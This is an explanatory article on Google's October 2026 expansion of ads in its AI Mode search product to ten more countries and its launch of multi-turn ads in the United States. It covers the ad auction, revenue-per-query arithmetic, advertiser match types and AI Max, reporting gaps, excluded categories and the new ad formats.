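# Google's October 2026 expansion of ads in AI Mode and its launch of multi-turn ads

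## AI Mode and how Google sells search ads

AI Mode is Google's conversational search product. The user types or speaks a question, or uploads a picture, and one of Google's Gemini models writes an answer with links to web pages. The user can then ask follow-up questions. Google introduced AI Mode in the United States in March 2025 and later began selling ads in it. On October 28, 2026, it said it would expand those ads to ten more countries. The same day, it launched multi-turn ads in the United States. These ads appear with answers to follow-up questions as well as with the first answer.

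Ads on Google Search and related services bring in about half the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the third quarter of 2026, they brought in roughly $63.3 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion, according to figures in Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A small change in how often people see or click search ads is therefore worth a lot of money.

### What happens when someone asks a question

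Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model generates related searches (the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, how to prevent weeds) and runs them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from its index of the web, and the model writes an answer from those pages, with links to the ones that support it. The general name for writing from retrieved documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

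Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of search, has said that a single request can trigger tens, hundreds or even thousands of hidden searches, according to an explainer from PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising. The explainer also describes a dispute about where the pages come from. Experiments by the agency DEJAN suggest that AI Mode uses a faster, lower-quality retrieval system called FastSearch instead of the full search ranking, but Google has not confirmed this. PPC Land reported in October 2025 that when the software's confidence in a generated answer is too low, AI Mode shows a set of web links instead.

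AI Mode keeps the earlier exchange as context, so someone who has just read about herbicides can ask "which of these is safe for dogs?" without mentioning the lawn again. A turn is one question and its answer, and a conversation can have many turns. The data notes to Google's May 2026 report, *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, define a follow-up as any query after the first one in the same thread. Users can also resume an old conversation where they left off.

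Google changes the model behind AI Mode fairly often. AI Mode started on a custom version of Gemini 2.0 and had moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash as its default by May 2026, though by August some practitioners thought most users were getting the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. PPC Land points out that Google doesn't name a default model in its documentation, so outsiders may not notice a switch. Tests of AI Mode's answers, or of the ads shown with them, therefore reflect the model in use at the time.

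### AI Overviews and the Gemini app

Google has two other AI products that people easily confuse with AI Mode. One is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of the ordinary results page. Google launched them in 2024, and they appear only on searches where its software rates a summary as a useful addition to the normal results. An older version of Google's documentation says that often no summary appears. AI Mode grew out of complaints about this, and it gave users a place to go for an AI answer. *A closer look inside AI Mode* (Marini, 2025), a company account of the product's development, says Google researchers found that some users were trying to make more AI answers appear and could not predict when they would.

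AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different answers and links in each. Measurements of AI Overviews, including their ads, are therefore weak evidence about AI Mode.

AI Overviews and AI Mode are becoming less distinct, however. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that users could now move seamlessly from an AI Overview into a conversation in AI Mode. In July, on the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described the two as a single search experience. A person who reads a summary on the ordinary results page and asks a follow-up question can thus end up in AI Mode without intending to. Some of AI Mode's growth probably comes from this route, though Google has not said how much.

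The Gemini app is a separate assistant outside Google Search. Fox says Search is anchored to the web, while the app is organized around the user's own tasks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. Alphabet's earnings documents for that quarter do not mention advertising in the app. AI Mode also has more than a billion monthly users, so a "billion users" headline could refer to either product.

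### Launch, spread and use

Google first offered AI Mode on March 5, 2025, as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. It dropped the waitlist on May 1. On May 20, as Reid (2025) announced in *AI in Search*, it began opening the product to everyone in the country without requiring them to sign up for experiments. India followed in June and the United Kingdom in July. On October 7, 2025, Google added more than 40 countries and territories and more than 35 languages, which brought the total to over 200 countries and territories. AI Mode was therefore available almost everywhere a year before Google announced the expansion of its ads in October 2026.

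Google has published both daily and monthly user counts for AI Mode. It had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. In May 2026, Mohan (2026) reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* that it had more than one billion monthly users worldwide and that queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Pichai repeated the one-billion figure in July. The daily and monthly counts can't be compared to measure growth, because a monthly count includes everyone who used AI Mode even once that month, and a daily count excludes most of those people.

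Clickstream data from the firm Datos, which record what people do in their browsers, put AI Mode below 0.2% of desktop search events in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. This does not contradict Google's count of a billion monthly users, because Datos measured a share of searches, not people, and left out phones and other countries. But the low share is a reason not to assume that all of those users have moved their searching to AI Mode. The number of queries matters more for advertising than the number of users, and Google has published growth rates for AI Mode queries without the totals.

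Google says AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary search queries. It gave nearly the same ratio in October 2025, February 2026, May 2026 and October 2026, so the extra length seems to be a stable feature of how people use the product.

The share of AI Mode queries that go beyond text has risen. In February 2026, Alphabet said that nearly one in six used voice or images. In the United States, the share was more than one in six, according to the May report. In October, Pichai said that one in five involved voice, images or documents, as Kanchwala reports. Some of the latest increase may come from counting documents, and the October figure has no stated country.

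These figures also tend to lose their qualifiers when repeated. The May report applied the one-in-six figure to AI Mode searches, but Mohan's blog post about the report applied it to all searches in the United States. In October, Mohan told listeners of Google's advertising podcast that "one in every six searches is multimodal," without giving a market, period or baseline (Rijo, 2026, *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*). The narrower claim, about AI Mode searches in the United States, is the most reliable.

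The number of follow-up questions is the most relevant statistic for multi-turn ads, but Google has given few figures for it. According to the May report, follow-up queries in the United States had increased by more than 40% a month on average, which compounds to a factor of about 2.7 every quarter. Follow-ups may therefore be growing faster than AI Mode queries as a whole, but this is uncertain because the figure for all queries, "more than doubled", has no upper limit and may be worldwide. On the February call Pichai said only that a "significant portion" of queries led to a follow-up. Without the actual share, nobody outside Google can work out how much new space for ads the follow-up answers provide.

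### The ad auction

Google sells search ads through an auction that it runs each time a search could show ads. Advertisers either set the most they are willing to pay for a click or give Google a goal and let its software set the bid. Google ranks the ads by a combination of bid and expected quality. A large part of quality is how likely people are to click the ad. Google also considers how well the ad fits the search and how useful the linked page is. Ads that fall below a minimum standard do not appear.

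The advertiser usually pays only if someone clicks, so Google does not just pick the highest bid. In an invented example where the chance of a click stands in for quality, advertiser A bids $3.00 and has a 2% chance of a click, so each showing of its ad is worth up to 6 cents to Google. Advertiser B bids $2.00 but has a 4% chance, so each showing is worth up to 8 cents, and B gets the higher position. In a simplified version of the pricing rule, B then pays just enough per click to match A's 6 cents per showing, or $1.50 (6 cents divided by 4%). Google's real formula has more factors, and the company does not publish their weights, but the logic is similar.

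Google has to work out which ads are relevant before it can run an auction, and long conversational questions make this harder. Advertisers traditionally chose keywords, the short phrases they expected customers to type. Few will have chosen a forty-word question about clover, a sloping lawn and a dog. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said on the Alphabet call in February that Gemini's ability to identify what users want had made it possible to show ads on longer searches that had been difficult to earn money from. According to Rijo, Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google's ads products, said on the October podcast that Google matches ads in AI Mode to both the query and the AI response. A question about weeds that never mentions a product could therefore bring up a herbicide ad if the answer recommends herbicide.

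### Revenue per query

Two measures come up constantly in discussions of search ads. Click-through rate is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times it was on display. Cost per click is the average price an advertiser pays for one click. Together with the number of ads on display, they determine monetization, meaning the advertising revenue that Google earns per search query:

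**revenue per query = ads shown per query × click-through rate × cost per click**

By arithmetic, dollars per query equals ads per query times clicks per ad times dollars per click, because the ads and clicks cancel out. This formula covers ads that advertisers pay for by the click. A "query" here is a question from the user, not one of the searches that the model generates in the background.

The numbers in this example are invented. Users enter 1,000 queries in AI Mode, of which 600 open a conversation and 400 are follow-ups. Google shows 300 ads, or 0.3 per query, each with the first answer in a conversation. Users click 12 ads, a click-through rate of 4%, and each click costs the advertiser $2.00. Revenue per query is 0.3 × 0.04 × $2.00, or 2.4 cents.

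Now suppose Google adds 200 ads under the follow-up answers, and people click only 2 of them. There are now 0.5 ads per query, and the overall click-through rate has dropped to 2.8% (14 clicks on 500 ads). At the same price per click, revenue per query has risen to 2.8 cents. So ads that users mostly ignore can lower the click-through rate and still make Google more money, provided they don't take clicks away from existing ads. Similarly, little can be inferred about revenue from a rising click-through rate without knowing the number of ads and the price per click.

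Click-through rates also depend on what counts as one ad. Google often groups several product cards into a sponsored unit, a block under a single "Sponsored" label. If a four-card unit gets one click, its click-through rate is four times as high when the unit counts as one ad as when each card counts separately, though the revenue is the same. Rates from different sources are comparable only if they use the same definition of an ad.

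Ad prices can also change when Google adds space for ads. More space could make positions cheaper to win, while better matching could lead advertisers to bid more. Cost per click across Google's search ads rose 4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), but that average doesn't isolate the effect of AI Mode.

Total revenue also depends on the number of queries. Pichai says AI Mode leads people to search more. If he is right, AI Mode could earn less per query than ordinary search and still increase Google's total revenue. If people are instead using AI Mode for searches they would have made on the ordinary results page, lower revenue per query reduces the total.

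## The announcement and the countries it covers

Google announced the expansion in a blog post of fewer than 200 words by Shashi Thakur, the vice president who runs its search ads. Rijo (2026) quotes most of it in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode*. Thakur wrote that Google was "scaling" the ads in ten countries: India, Pakistan, Malaysia, Singapore, the Philippines, Kenya, Nigeria, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Google planned to add more places in the fourth quarter of 2026, "including Brazil, Mexico, and the United Kingdom." The post also announced multi-turn ads in the United States and promised that ads would carry a "Sponsored" label. Thakur added that people are comfortable with the ads and click on sponsored and unpaid product listings at similar rates.

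Google published the post on the day Alphabet reported slower growth in search advertising. On the earnings call, Schindler said the company was taking its "monetization footprint global for the first time" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*). The ads cover only 11 countries, including the United States, or about one in twenty of the more than 200 countries and territories where AI Mode is available. They probably reach a much larger share of its users, since the United States and India are among Google's biggest markets.

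The two parts of the announcement cover different countries. Google launched multi-turn ads only in the United States, so a user in Sydney or Lagos should for now see ads with the first answer but not with the follow-ups. The help page quoted the same evening in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) describes ads "across follow-up questions in AI Mode" without naming a country in that passage, so Thakur's more specific post is the better guide. The format was running in the United States by November 6, when Schwartz saw it in a test described in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026).

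Google's promise to label the ads continues an existing practice. In February 2026, it described a shopping format for AI Mode as "clearly marked as sponsored," and it makes the same commitment on the help page for ads in both AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Thakur gave no start date for any of the ten countries. Rijo treats the ads as having started there, but Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, written for the technology site Android Authority the day after the post, told readers outside the United States that their ad-free experience was "about to change." Either reading fits "scaling," which could mean that Google turned the ads on all at once on October 28 or increased them over several weeks.

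### Two years of ads in AI answers

Google put ads in AI Overviews first and brought them to AI Mode later.

| Date | Product | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2024 | AI Overviews | Ads start on phones in the United States |
| May 21, 2025 | AI Overviews | Google extends the ads to desktop computers in the United States |
| May 21, 2025 | AI Mode | Google says it is starting to test ads |
| December 19, 2025 | AI Overviews | Ads expand to 11 more countries, in English |
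| February 11, 2026 | AI Mode | Google announces a test of shopping ads that show retailers |
| May 20, 2026 | AI Mode | Google announces tests of more ad formats |
| October 28, 2026 | AI Mode | Google announces ads in ten more countries and multi-turn ads in the United States |

Accounts differ slightly on when the second step, ads in AI Mode, began. Schwartz writes that Google "initially launched" them in May 2025, while a timeline in PPC Land's *Google quietly expands AI Overview ads to 11 countries without fanfare* puts the first tests in the third quarter of that year. In *More opportunities for your business on Google Search*, Google (2025) wrote on May 21 that it was "starting to test ads in AI Mode" and that they could appear below an answer or inside it. In its example, a user asks how to build a website for a small business on a tight budget, and AI Mode replies with step-by-step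 advice, which an ad for a website builder might accompany. Google therefore announced a test in May 2025, but users may not have seen many of the ads until the summer.

In its review of its 2025 advertising products, Google wrote that it was still "testing ads in AI Mode in the US." Its next two announcements concerned new formats. In an annual letter to the industry in February 2026, Vidhya Srinivasan, who heads Google's ads and commerce business, described an ad that shows which retailers sell the products a user is looking at. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads New AI Mode Shopping Ad* (2026) quotes Srinivasan as saying that Google was testing similar formats outside retail, for instance in travel. In May, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) introduced further experiments. Google could have been testing these formats while its older ones ran normally,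 so neither announcement shows when ordinary ads in AI Mode stopped being a test in the United States.

A launch date is also a poor guide to how often people see the ads. Ads in AI Overviews had officially been live in the United States for more than 13 months when Adthena, a firm that monitors search ads, found some on November 24, 2025. PPC Land describes Adthena as the first platform to detect them. Adthena found 13 in 25,000 results pages, or about one page in 1,900. Google may have kept the ads rare on purpose, or Adthena's sample may have included few of the searches that trigger them. Google has made ads in AI Mode possible in Kenya by including it on the October 2026 list, but a typical user in Nairobi may not see them.

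### The report of ads in India in 2025

One earlier report contradicts this order of events. *Google Brings Ads to AI Mode in US and India*, Wilkinson's August 2025 article for the affiliate-marketing site Hello Partner, said that ads in AI Mode were live in both countries, in English, on phones and desktop computers. It cited Google Marketing Live India, Google's July event for advertisers. If the article was right, India had the ads more than a year before Thakur listed it as a new market.

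The claim that Google was already showing ads in AI Mode in India was probably wrong. In October 2025 Google told the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, "We are still only testing ads in AI Mode in the US," and added that it had shared no information about a launch or plans anywhere else (*Google: Ads Coming Soon To AI Mode In EU*, 2025). Google would have had little to gain from denying ads that anyone in India could photograph. Google's review of 2025 also mentions only the American test, and PPC Land's December article describes ads in AI Mode as an experiment in the United States.

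Wilkinson's article also said that Google had announced ads in AI Overviews for India at the July event. Those ads did not reach India until December. Most likely, Google told Indian advertisers that the ads were coming and the article reported them as already running.

A similar mix-up prompted Google's statement in October. Frederik Boysen, who had attended a Google event for advertisers, wrote on LinkedIn that ads would be in AI Mode in the European Union "very, very shortly." But Boysen's own photograph of the slide shows that Google was promising ads in AI Overviews, in "select English markets," by the end of 2025. Announcements at such events are weak evidence of a launch, especially when they are reported secondhand and concern two products with similar names.

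### The December list without Indonesia

All ten countries in Google's October 2026 expansion had already received ads in AI Overviews in December 2025. The December list had one more country, Indonesia, which, as Rijo noticed, is missing from Thakur's post.

Google disclosed the December expansion by editing a help page, without a blog post. The page had previously said that the ads would "expand to select English speaking countries soon," and advertisers discovered the change there. In October 2026, the company published a signed post, and Schindler mentioned the expansion to investors. The added publicity makes the October step look newer than it was, because Google had already brought ads to another kind of AI answer in these ten countries ten months earlier.

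Reusing the list makes practical sense because Google had already been matching local advertisers' ads to AI-written answers in these markets. Google has not given this as its reason, though, and Thakur doesn't explain in the post why Indonesia is no longer on the list.

### English, and what Brazil and Mexico would change

English is an official language in most of the ten countries and is widely used in business in the rest. Google had limited the December ads to searches in English, and *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the October expansion as being in English too. Rijo also calls the list English-only. The parts of Thakur's post that Rijo quotes don't mention language, so the evidence for the limit comes from these trade reports and the match with December.

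Indonesia fits the pattern because people there use English less in daily life than in any of the other 10 countries on the December list, so an English-only product would have been least useful there. That is a plausible reason why Google left it out, but weak demand from advertisers or a local obstacle would explain the omission equally well.

Google added more than 35 languages to AI Mode in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google expands AI Mode to over 40 countries and territories*. If the ads are in English only, people who use AI Mode in those languages won't see them, even in countries the expansion covers. Counting countries would then overstate the expansion's reach, probably most of all in India and Pakistan, where a great many people search in languages other than English.

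This limit would be hard to keep in Brazil and Mexico, where most people search in Portuguese and Spanish. Google could add both countries and keep the ads in English, but the ads would then reach mainly tourists, foreign residents and some bilingual users, and such a launch would hardly be worth announcing. A full launch in either country would almost certainly bring the first ads in AI Mode in a language other than English. Thakur called the next group "locales," which software companies often use to mean a combination of language and region, though the word may just mean countries here.

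If Google could match ads to AI answers in Spanish, language would no longer keep it from showing them in Mexico, Argentina, Colombia or Spain, or to Spanish speakers in the United States. The United Kingdom was missing from the December list and from the first ten countries in October, even though it is English-speaking and AI Mode opened there in July 2025, before it reached most of the world. Google must therefore consider more than language when it chooses markets, but it has not said why it left out the United Kingdom.

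### The European Union

Thakur named no EU country among the ten countries or the three planned for the fourth quarter. Thakur's post uses the word "including", however, so it may not name every country. AI Mode itself is available in the EU, and *AI Mode has landed*, a Google guide for marketers by Adams and Sinclair, lists Austria and Belgium among the countries that received it. When Boysen's LinkedIn post circulated in October 2025, Google said it had "not disclosed any plans to bring ads in AI Mode to the EU."

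Google has given no reason for this. Gulf News' *AI Mode goes global* attributes Europe's long wait for AI Mode itself to data regulation and content rules, but it doesn't apply that explanation to the ads, and AI Mode has since launched there without them. Language explains some of the gap, since people in most EU countries search mainly in languages other than English. But it doesn't explain the absence of Ireland, where most people speak English and the population is about the same as New Zealand's.

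OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has been more open about its plans for Europe. Nexo Jornal's *O que os anúncios em chatbots mudam na publicidade digital* (August 2026) reported that ChatGPT had begun showing ads to Brazilians on its free plan and that OpenAI would test them in thirty European countries. OpenAI evidently did not think European rules prevented it from testing ads in AI answers. This is only weak evidence about Google, which runs a far larger advertising business and may face different obligations. In Brazil, Google would be following a competitor.

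### The fourth-quarter markets in early December

By December 5, 2026, there appear to have been no news reports of ads running in AI Mode in Brazil or the United Kingdom. The situation in Mexico is unclear. *Google libera reservas, aluguel de carros e compras pelo Modo IA* (Fraga, 2026) reported on December 1 that Brazilians could now use AI Mode to book restaurants, rent cars from Localiza and shop at Carrefour. Buying from a retailer in AI Mode is different from seeing an ad the retailer paid for, so this launch is not evidence that ads have started there. At most it suggests that Google is preparing AI Mode for commerce in Brazil.

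The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the ads have not started. Google's December 2025 expansion began with an edit to a help page, and if the new ads appear as rarely as the early ones in AI Overviews, they could run for weeks before anyone posted a screenshot. It is also too early to say that Google is behind schedule. In May 2025 the company promised to bring ads in AI Overviews to more countries "later this year," and it did so 12 days before the end of the year. If it follows the same timetable in 2026, the ads will arrive in the second half of December.

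## How advertisers enter AI Mode and what they control

In the ten new countries, Google takes ads for AI Mode from campaigns that businesses already run on its search engine. Businesses don't sign up separately, and Rijo reports that they can't switch off AI Mode on its own. Three kinds of campaign are eligible. In a Search campaign, the advertiser writes text ads and usually chooses keywords. In a Shopping campaign, a retailer uploads a list of products with prices and pictures, and Google matches them to searches. In a Performance Max campaign, the advertiser supplies text, images, a budget and a goal, and Google's software decides where to show ads across Search, YouTube and its other services. *Beyond blue links*, a guide by the agency Smarter Ecommerce, says that another Google campaign type, Demand Gen, can't reach AI answers because it does not run on Search.

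A hypothetical company in Delhi sells air purifiers online. It runs a Search campaign with the keyword "air purifier for bedroom" and a Shopping campaign that lists its 12 models, both set up for the ordinary results page. When Google turns on AI Mode ads in India, both campaigns also become eligible to appear in AI Mode, though only in English conversations if the trade press is right about the language limit.

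### From a question to an ad

Suppose someone in Delhi asks AI Mode, "Why does my flat get so dusty every November, and how do I keep it clean?" The question names no product. AI Mode tells them to shut the windows on bad days, mop with a damp cloth and run an air purifier.

Google explains the next step most fully on its help page *About ads and AI Overviews*. Its software looks for signs that the user may want to buy something (commercial intent) and for good ads relevant to the question. To appear inside an AI Overview, an ad must also be relevant to what the overview recommends. Google's example is a user who asks why a pool is green and how to clean it. The question is not directly commercial, but the overview suggests vacuuming up debris, so Google can show ads for pool vacuum cleaners.

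Judging by Marvin's remarks in October, Google matches ads in AI Mode the same way, so the Delhi company's ad could appear here. If the answer had covered only windows and mopping, the ad probably couldn't have appeared. Whether the company can reach this customer therefore depends partly on text that a Gemini model writes and that the company can't see in advance.

*Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that Google updated its privacy policy in October 2026 so that information from a person's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts can shape the ads they see in AI Mode. Two people who ask the same question could therefore see different ads.

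Ads that match the user's question go into an auction. If two campaigns from the same advertiser match, one using AI Max and the other Performance Max, Google shows the ad with the higher Ad Rank, the score that decides the auction.

### What broad match and AI Max add

Advertisers choose how loosely Google may interpret each keyword. Exact match covers searches with the same meaning as the keyword, and phrase match covers searches that include its meaning. Broad match covers anything Google considers related, so the keyword "air purifier for bedroom" might match the question about dust.

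AI Max is a setting that advertisers can turn on in a Search campaign. According to the trade site Search Engine Land, Marvin explained in May 2026 that the setting makes exact and phrase match keywords behave like broad match. It also adds "keywordless" matching, in which Google uses the advertiser's ads, web pages and existing keywords to find other searches that might suit the advertiser. If the Delhi company has a web page about smoke from Diwali fireworks, AI Max could match its ad to a question about smoke even though none of its keywords mention smoke.

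AI Max can also change the ad. One feature rewrites headlines and descriptions to suit the search. Another, which Google calls final URL expansion, can send the user to a different page of the advertiser's site. The person with the dusty flat might see a headline about dust that leads to a page about filters.

Advertisers don't need AI Max to reach AI Mode, though many had assumed they would. Marvin said in May that broad match keywords were enough. PPC Land's *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test* reports that Google's documentation was stricter, requiring either AI Max or Performance Max with AI-written text. That requirement probably applied to the newer ad formats, because Marvin later named AI Max and Performance Max as the way to get them.

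Some advertisers are getting AI Max by default. Since September 2026, Google has been converting campaigns that used two older automation settings, according to its *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns*. It had planned to convert Dynamic Search Ads at the same time, but PPC Land reports that it postponed the change to February 2027.

### Exact and phrase match keywords

Since October 28, 2026 at the latest, exact and phrase match keywords have been able to reach AI Mode without AI Max, but only when the user is plainly looking for a product or service. Published guidance conflicts on this, mostly because some of it predates the change.

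Google listed Performance Max, Shopping, and Search campaigns with broad match as eligible when it announced its first test in May 2025. In December 2025, Search Engine Land reported Marvin's clarification that exact match keywords did not trigger ads inside AI Overviews and no longer stopped the same advertiser's broad match keywords from triggering them. Advertisers could still stay out of AI answers by avoiding broad match and the automated campaigns.

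On September 3, 2026, Anthony Higman, the founder of ADSQUIRE, wrote on LinkedIn that Google was showing ads in AI Mode from ordinary Search campaigns with restrictive match types. He had checked this in several campaigns. Marvin called it a "small experiment that recently kicked off" and wrote that it covered only cases of "explicit and direct user intent," according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Tests Serving Search Ads With Restrictive Match Types* (2026).

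Higman didn't accept that the change was small, because other advertisers were seeing it too and the old rule had been the only barrier. Google named no countries, share of accounts or end date, so nobody outside the company could check its size. But Higman was right about the direction of the change. Less than eight weeks later, on the day it announced the expansion, Google rewrote its help page to make exact and phrase match keywords eligible in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google did not mention this in Thakur's post, and the trade press largely missed it until December. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews* that Google confirmed the change is live and no longer an experiment.

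The new rule has two halves. The keywords qualify when a query shows "direct commercial intent," for which Google's example is "pool vacuum cleaners." They "aren't eligible for contextual matching on broader exploratory questions." For the Delhi company, that works out as follows:

| How the company's ad could match | "Air purifier for bedroom" | "Why does my flat get so dusty?" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or phrase match, without AI Max | Eligible | Not eligible |
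| Broad match | Eligible | Eligible |
| AI Max | Eligible | Eligible |
| Shopping or Performance Max | Eligible | Eligible |

An eligible ad still has to be relevant and win the auction. Google has not defined direct commercial intent beyond its example, and many questions fall between the two in the table. "Would a purifier help with the dust in my flat?" mentions a product but is a request for advice. Follow-ups are even harder to classify, since "Which one is quietest?" is clearly a shopping question only when it follows something like a list of purifiers. The rule refers to "a user's query" without specifying whether Google judges a follow-up alone or together with the earlier turns. The answer matters in the United States now, and it will matter to the Delhi company if multi-turn ads reach India.

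### No way to refuse AI Mode alone

Advertisers can't buy space only in AI Overviews and can't opt out of them, according to Google's help page. Rijo's articles on the October expansion say advertisers can't opt out of AI Mode either. The Delhi company could pause its campaigns, but its ads would then disappear from ordinary search results too. It could add negative keywords, which block its ads on searches containing particular words, but those apply to both AI Mode and ordinary search.

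Before the October rule, a company's best remaining way to keep its Search ads out of AI Mode was to use only exact and phrase match. With those settings, its ads can now appear when someone directly requests a product, but still not for exploratory questions. This loss of control is smaller than it appears, since someone who types "air purifier for bedroom" into AI Mode wants much the same thing as someone who types it into the ordinary search box. The company may still object if AI Mode visitors buy less often.

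Exact match had already become looser. Mike Ryan of the agency Smarter Ecommerce analyzed 383 million ad impressions from online retailers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. PPC Land reports that by July 2026, about 71% of the impressions credited to exact match keywords were actually exact matches, compared with nearly 100% in the first half of 2025. In an earlier case, an exact match keyword containing "hypoallergenic" triggered ads on 13 searches that did not mention allergies in those terms. By contrast, Microsoft's search engine gives exact match keywords priority over every other campaign type competing for the same ad space.

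Advertisers have more control over the content of their ads than over their placement. Google says that advertisers using AI Max can name brands they do or don't want to appear alongside, choose locations to reach, remove headlines written by Google's software and restrict which web pages it uses. They can also give written instructions. *We're expanding beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally* (Grover, 2026) gives the example "don't imply our products are cheap". None of these settings lets an advertiser choose between AI Mode and the ordinary results page.

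### What the reports show

Google Ads has no separate report for AI Mode. It counts ads in AI answers as "Top Ads," together with ads at the top of the ordinary results page. Marvin confirmed in May 2026 that this applied to both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google also does not separate results by turn. Rijo found in November that the company had published nothing about how often multi-turn ads appear or how they perform at each turn.

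Four reports are available to an advertiser using AI Max:

- The search terms report lists searches that brought up the ads, with the headlines and web pages Google used, and identifies matches made by AI Max.
- The keyword report gives results for each keyword.
- The asset report covers individual headlines, descriptions and other parts of an ad, including what Google spent on them and the resulting sales.
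- The landing pages report covers the pages that people reached.

These can show the Delhi company which headline sold purifiers, but not whether the buyer came from AI Mode. Suppose its ads appear 1,000 times, including 200 times in AI Mode, and get 40 clicks. The AI Mode ads might have received 2 clicks, a click-through rate of 1%, and the others 38, a rate of 4.75%. Or both groups might have had a rate of 4%, with 8 clicks and 32. The company sees the same total in either case, so it can't tell whether its ads do worse in AI Mode than in ordinary search or just as well.

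Advertisers might once have identified AI Mode traffic by its very long search terms. But in May 2026, according to PPC Land, Google began filling the search terms report with its software's interpretation of what people wanted instead of the words they typed. An advertiser could run an experiment that turns on AI Max for half of its traffic and compares sales, but the result would combine AI Mode with every other search that AI Max reached.

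Google explains on its help page that its reports focus on what will be "most actionable" and that ads in AI Overviews are at an early stage. It says it is still considering how to report on them. The argument about actionability is unconvincing, because an advertiser who knew that AI Mode clicks rarely led to sales could lower its bids or tighten its keywords. The early-stage argument was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, when Google sells ads in AI Overviews in 12 countries.

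### Objections to AI Max

Brad Geddes, an advertising specialist, argued in December 2025 that AI Max can take over searches that an advertiser's exact and phrase match keywords would have won, and then be credited with the sales. AI Max's reported sales would then overstate how many it had added. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Max Inferred Intent vs Raw Text* (2025) reports Marvin's reply to Geddes's examples. According to PPC Land, part of the explanation was that AI Max works from inferred intent. If a user types part of a search and autocomplete finishes it, AI Max may match it to a keyword that standard matching would have missed. That explains some odd entries in the reports, but it doesn't show how many of the sales would have happened without AI Max.

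Outside measurements of AI Max have been less favorable than Google's. Smarter Ecommerce studied more than 250 retail campaigns in 2025 and found that AI Max brought in about 35% less revenue than traditional match types for the same ad spending. Another tester, Xavier Mantica, paid $100.37 per conversion (a sale or other desired action) with AI Max and $43.97 with phrase match over four months. Google says using all of AI Max's features brings an average of 7% more conversions than using its search matching alone. It had earlier advertised a gain of 14%.

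These results can all be true. Google's 7% figure excludes retailers and compares one way of using AI Max with another, while Smarter Ecommerce studied retailers and compared AI Max with older methods. Smarter Ecommerce's comparison is more relevant to a retailer such as the Delhi company. But both cover AI Max everywhere it ran, so they don't show whether ads in AI Mode are a good buy.

### Sensitive categories

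Google does not show ads inside AI Overviews for adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare or politics. The list ends with "and more," so Google also excludes categories it doesn't name. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries*, the ban covers queries "related to these topics," so a user's question can rule out an advertiser in an unrelated business. The Delhi company sells a household appliance, but its ad could be excluded when a parent asks how to help a child with asthma during the smog season, because the question is about health.

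It is unclear whether the same list of exclusions applies to AI Mode. Google published it for AI Overviews, and Rijo mentions it only in connection with the December 2025 expansion of those ads. In October 2026 Google widened the help page to cover both products, which makes a shared list more likely. But Schwartz documents changes only to the page's introduction and the match types, not to the exclusions. The AI Overviews rule therefore doesn't establish whether an Indian bank or pharmacy can advertise in AI Mode.

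The ban would also have a different effect in AI Mode. On the ordinary results page, a bank barred from advertising inside an AI Overview can still advertise above or below it, because Google treats ads there as normal search ads. AI Mode has no separate ordinary results, so if Google applied the ban to ads below the answer as well as inside it, the bank could not advertise in AI Mode on those questions.

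### The formats announced in May 2026

Ordinary text and product ads in AI Mode can appear "below and integrated into" the answer. On May 20, 2026, at Google Marketing Live, its annual event for advertisers, Google announced four new ad formats and an expansion of an existing one, Direct Offers.

| Format | What the user sees | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted Answers | A sponsored entry among recommendations, such as a list of language apps | Inside the AI Mode answer |
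| Conversational Discovery ads | An ad that Gemini builds around the user's question | In AI Mode, with no exact position announced |
| AI-powered Shopping ads | Products with an explanation, written by Gemini, of why they may suit the user | In Search |
| Business Agent for Leads | A "Chat" button that opens a conversation based on the advertiser's website | Inside an ad in Search |
| Direct Offers | A discount or other deal | In the AI Mode answer |

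Google announced the Shopping ads and Business Agent for Search in general, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Shopping Ads, Business Agent For Leads & Direct Offers* reported that they were also coming to AI Mode. Keywords alone don't give advertisers all of these formats, and in September Marvin named AI Max and Performance Max as the way to get the latest ones, including Highlighted Answers. If the Delhi company keeps its exact match keyword and declines AI Max, the Search campaign using that keyword can show only text ads in AI Mode.

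Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads both include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer," a product evaluation written by Gemini that appears next to the advertiser's text. The explainer is independent in that the advertiser doesn't write it, but Google runs the model and earns money from the ad. Google does not explain in its announcement whether the evaluation would include drawbacks, such as a purifier being noisy or needing expensive filters. Users who trust the rest of the answer may trust the explainer as much.

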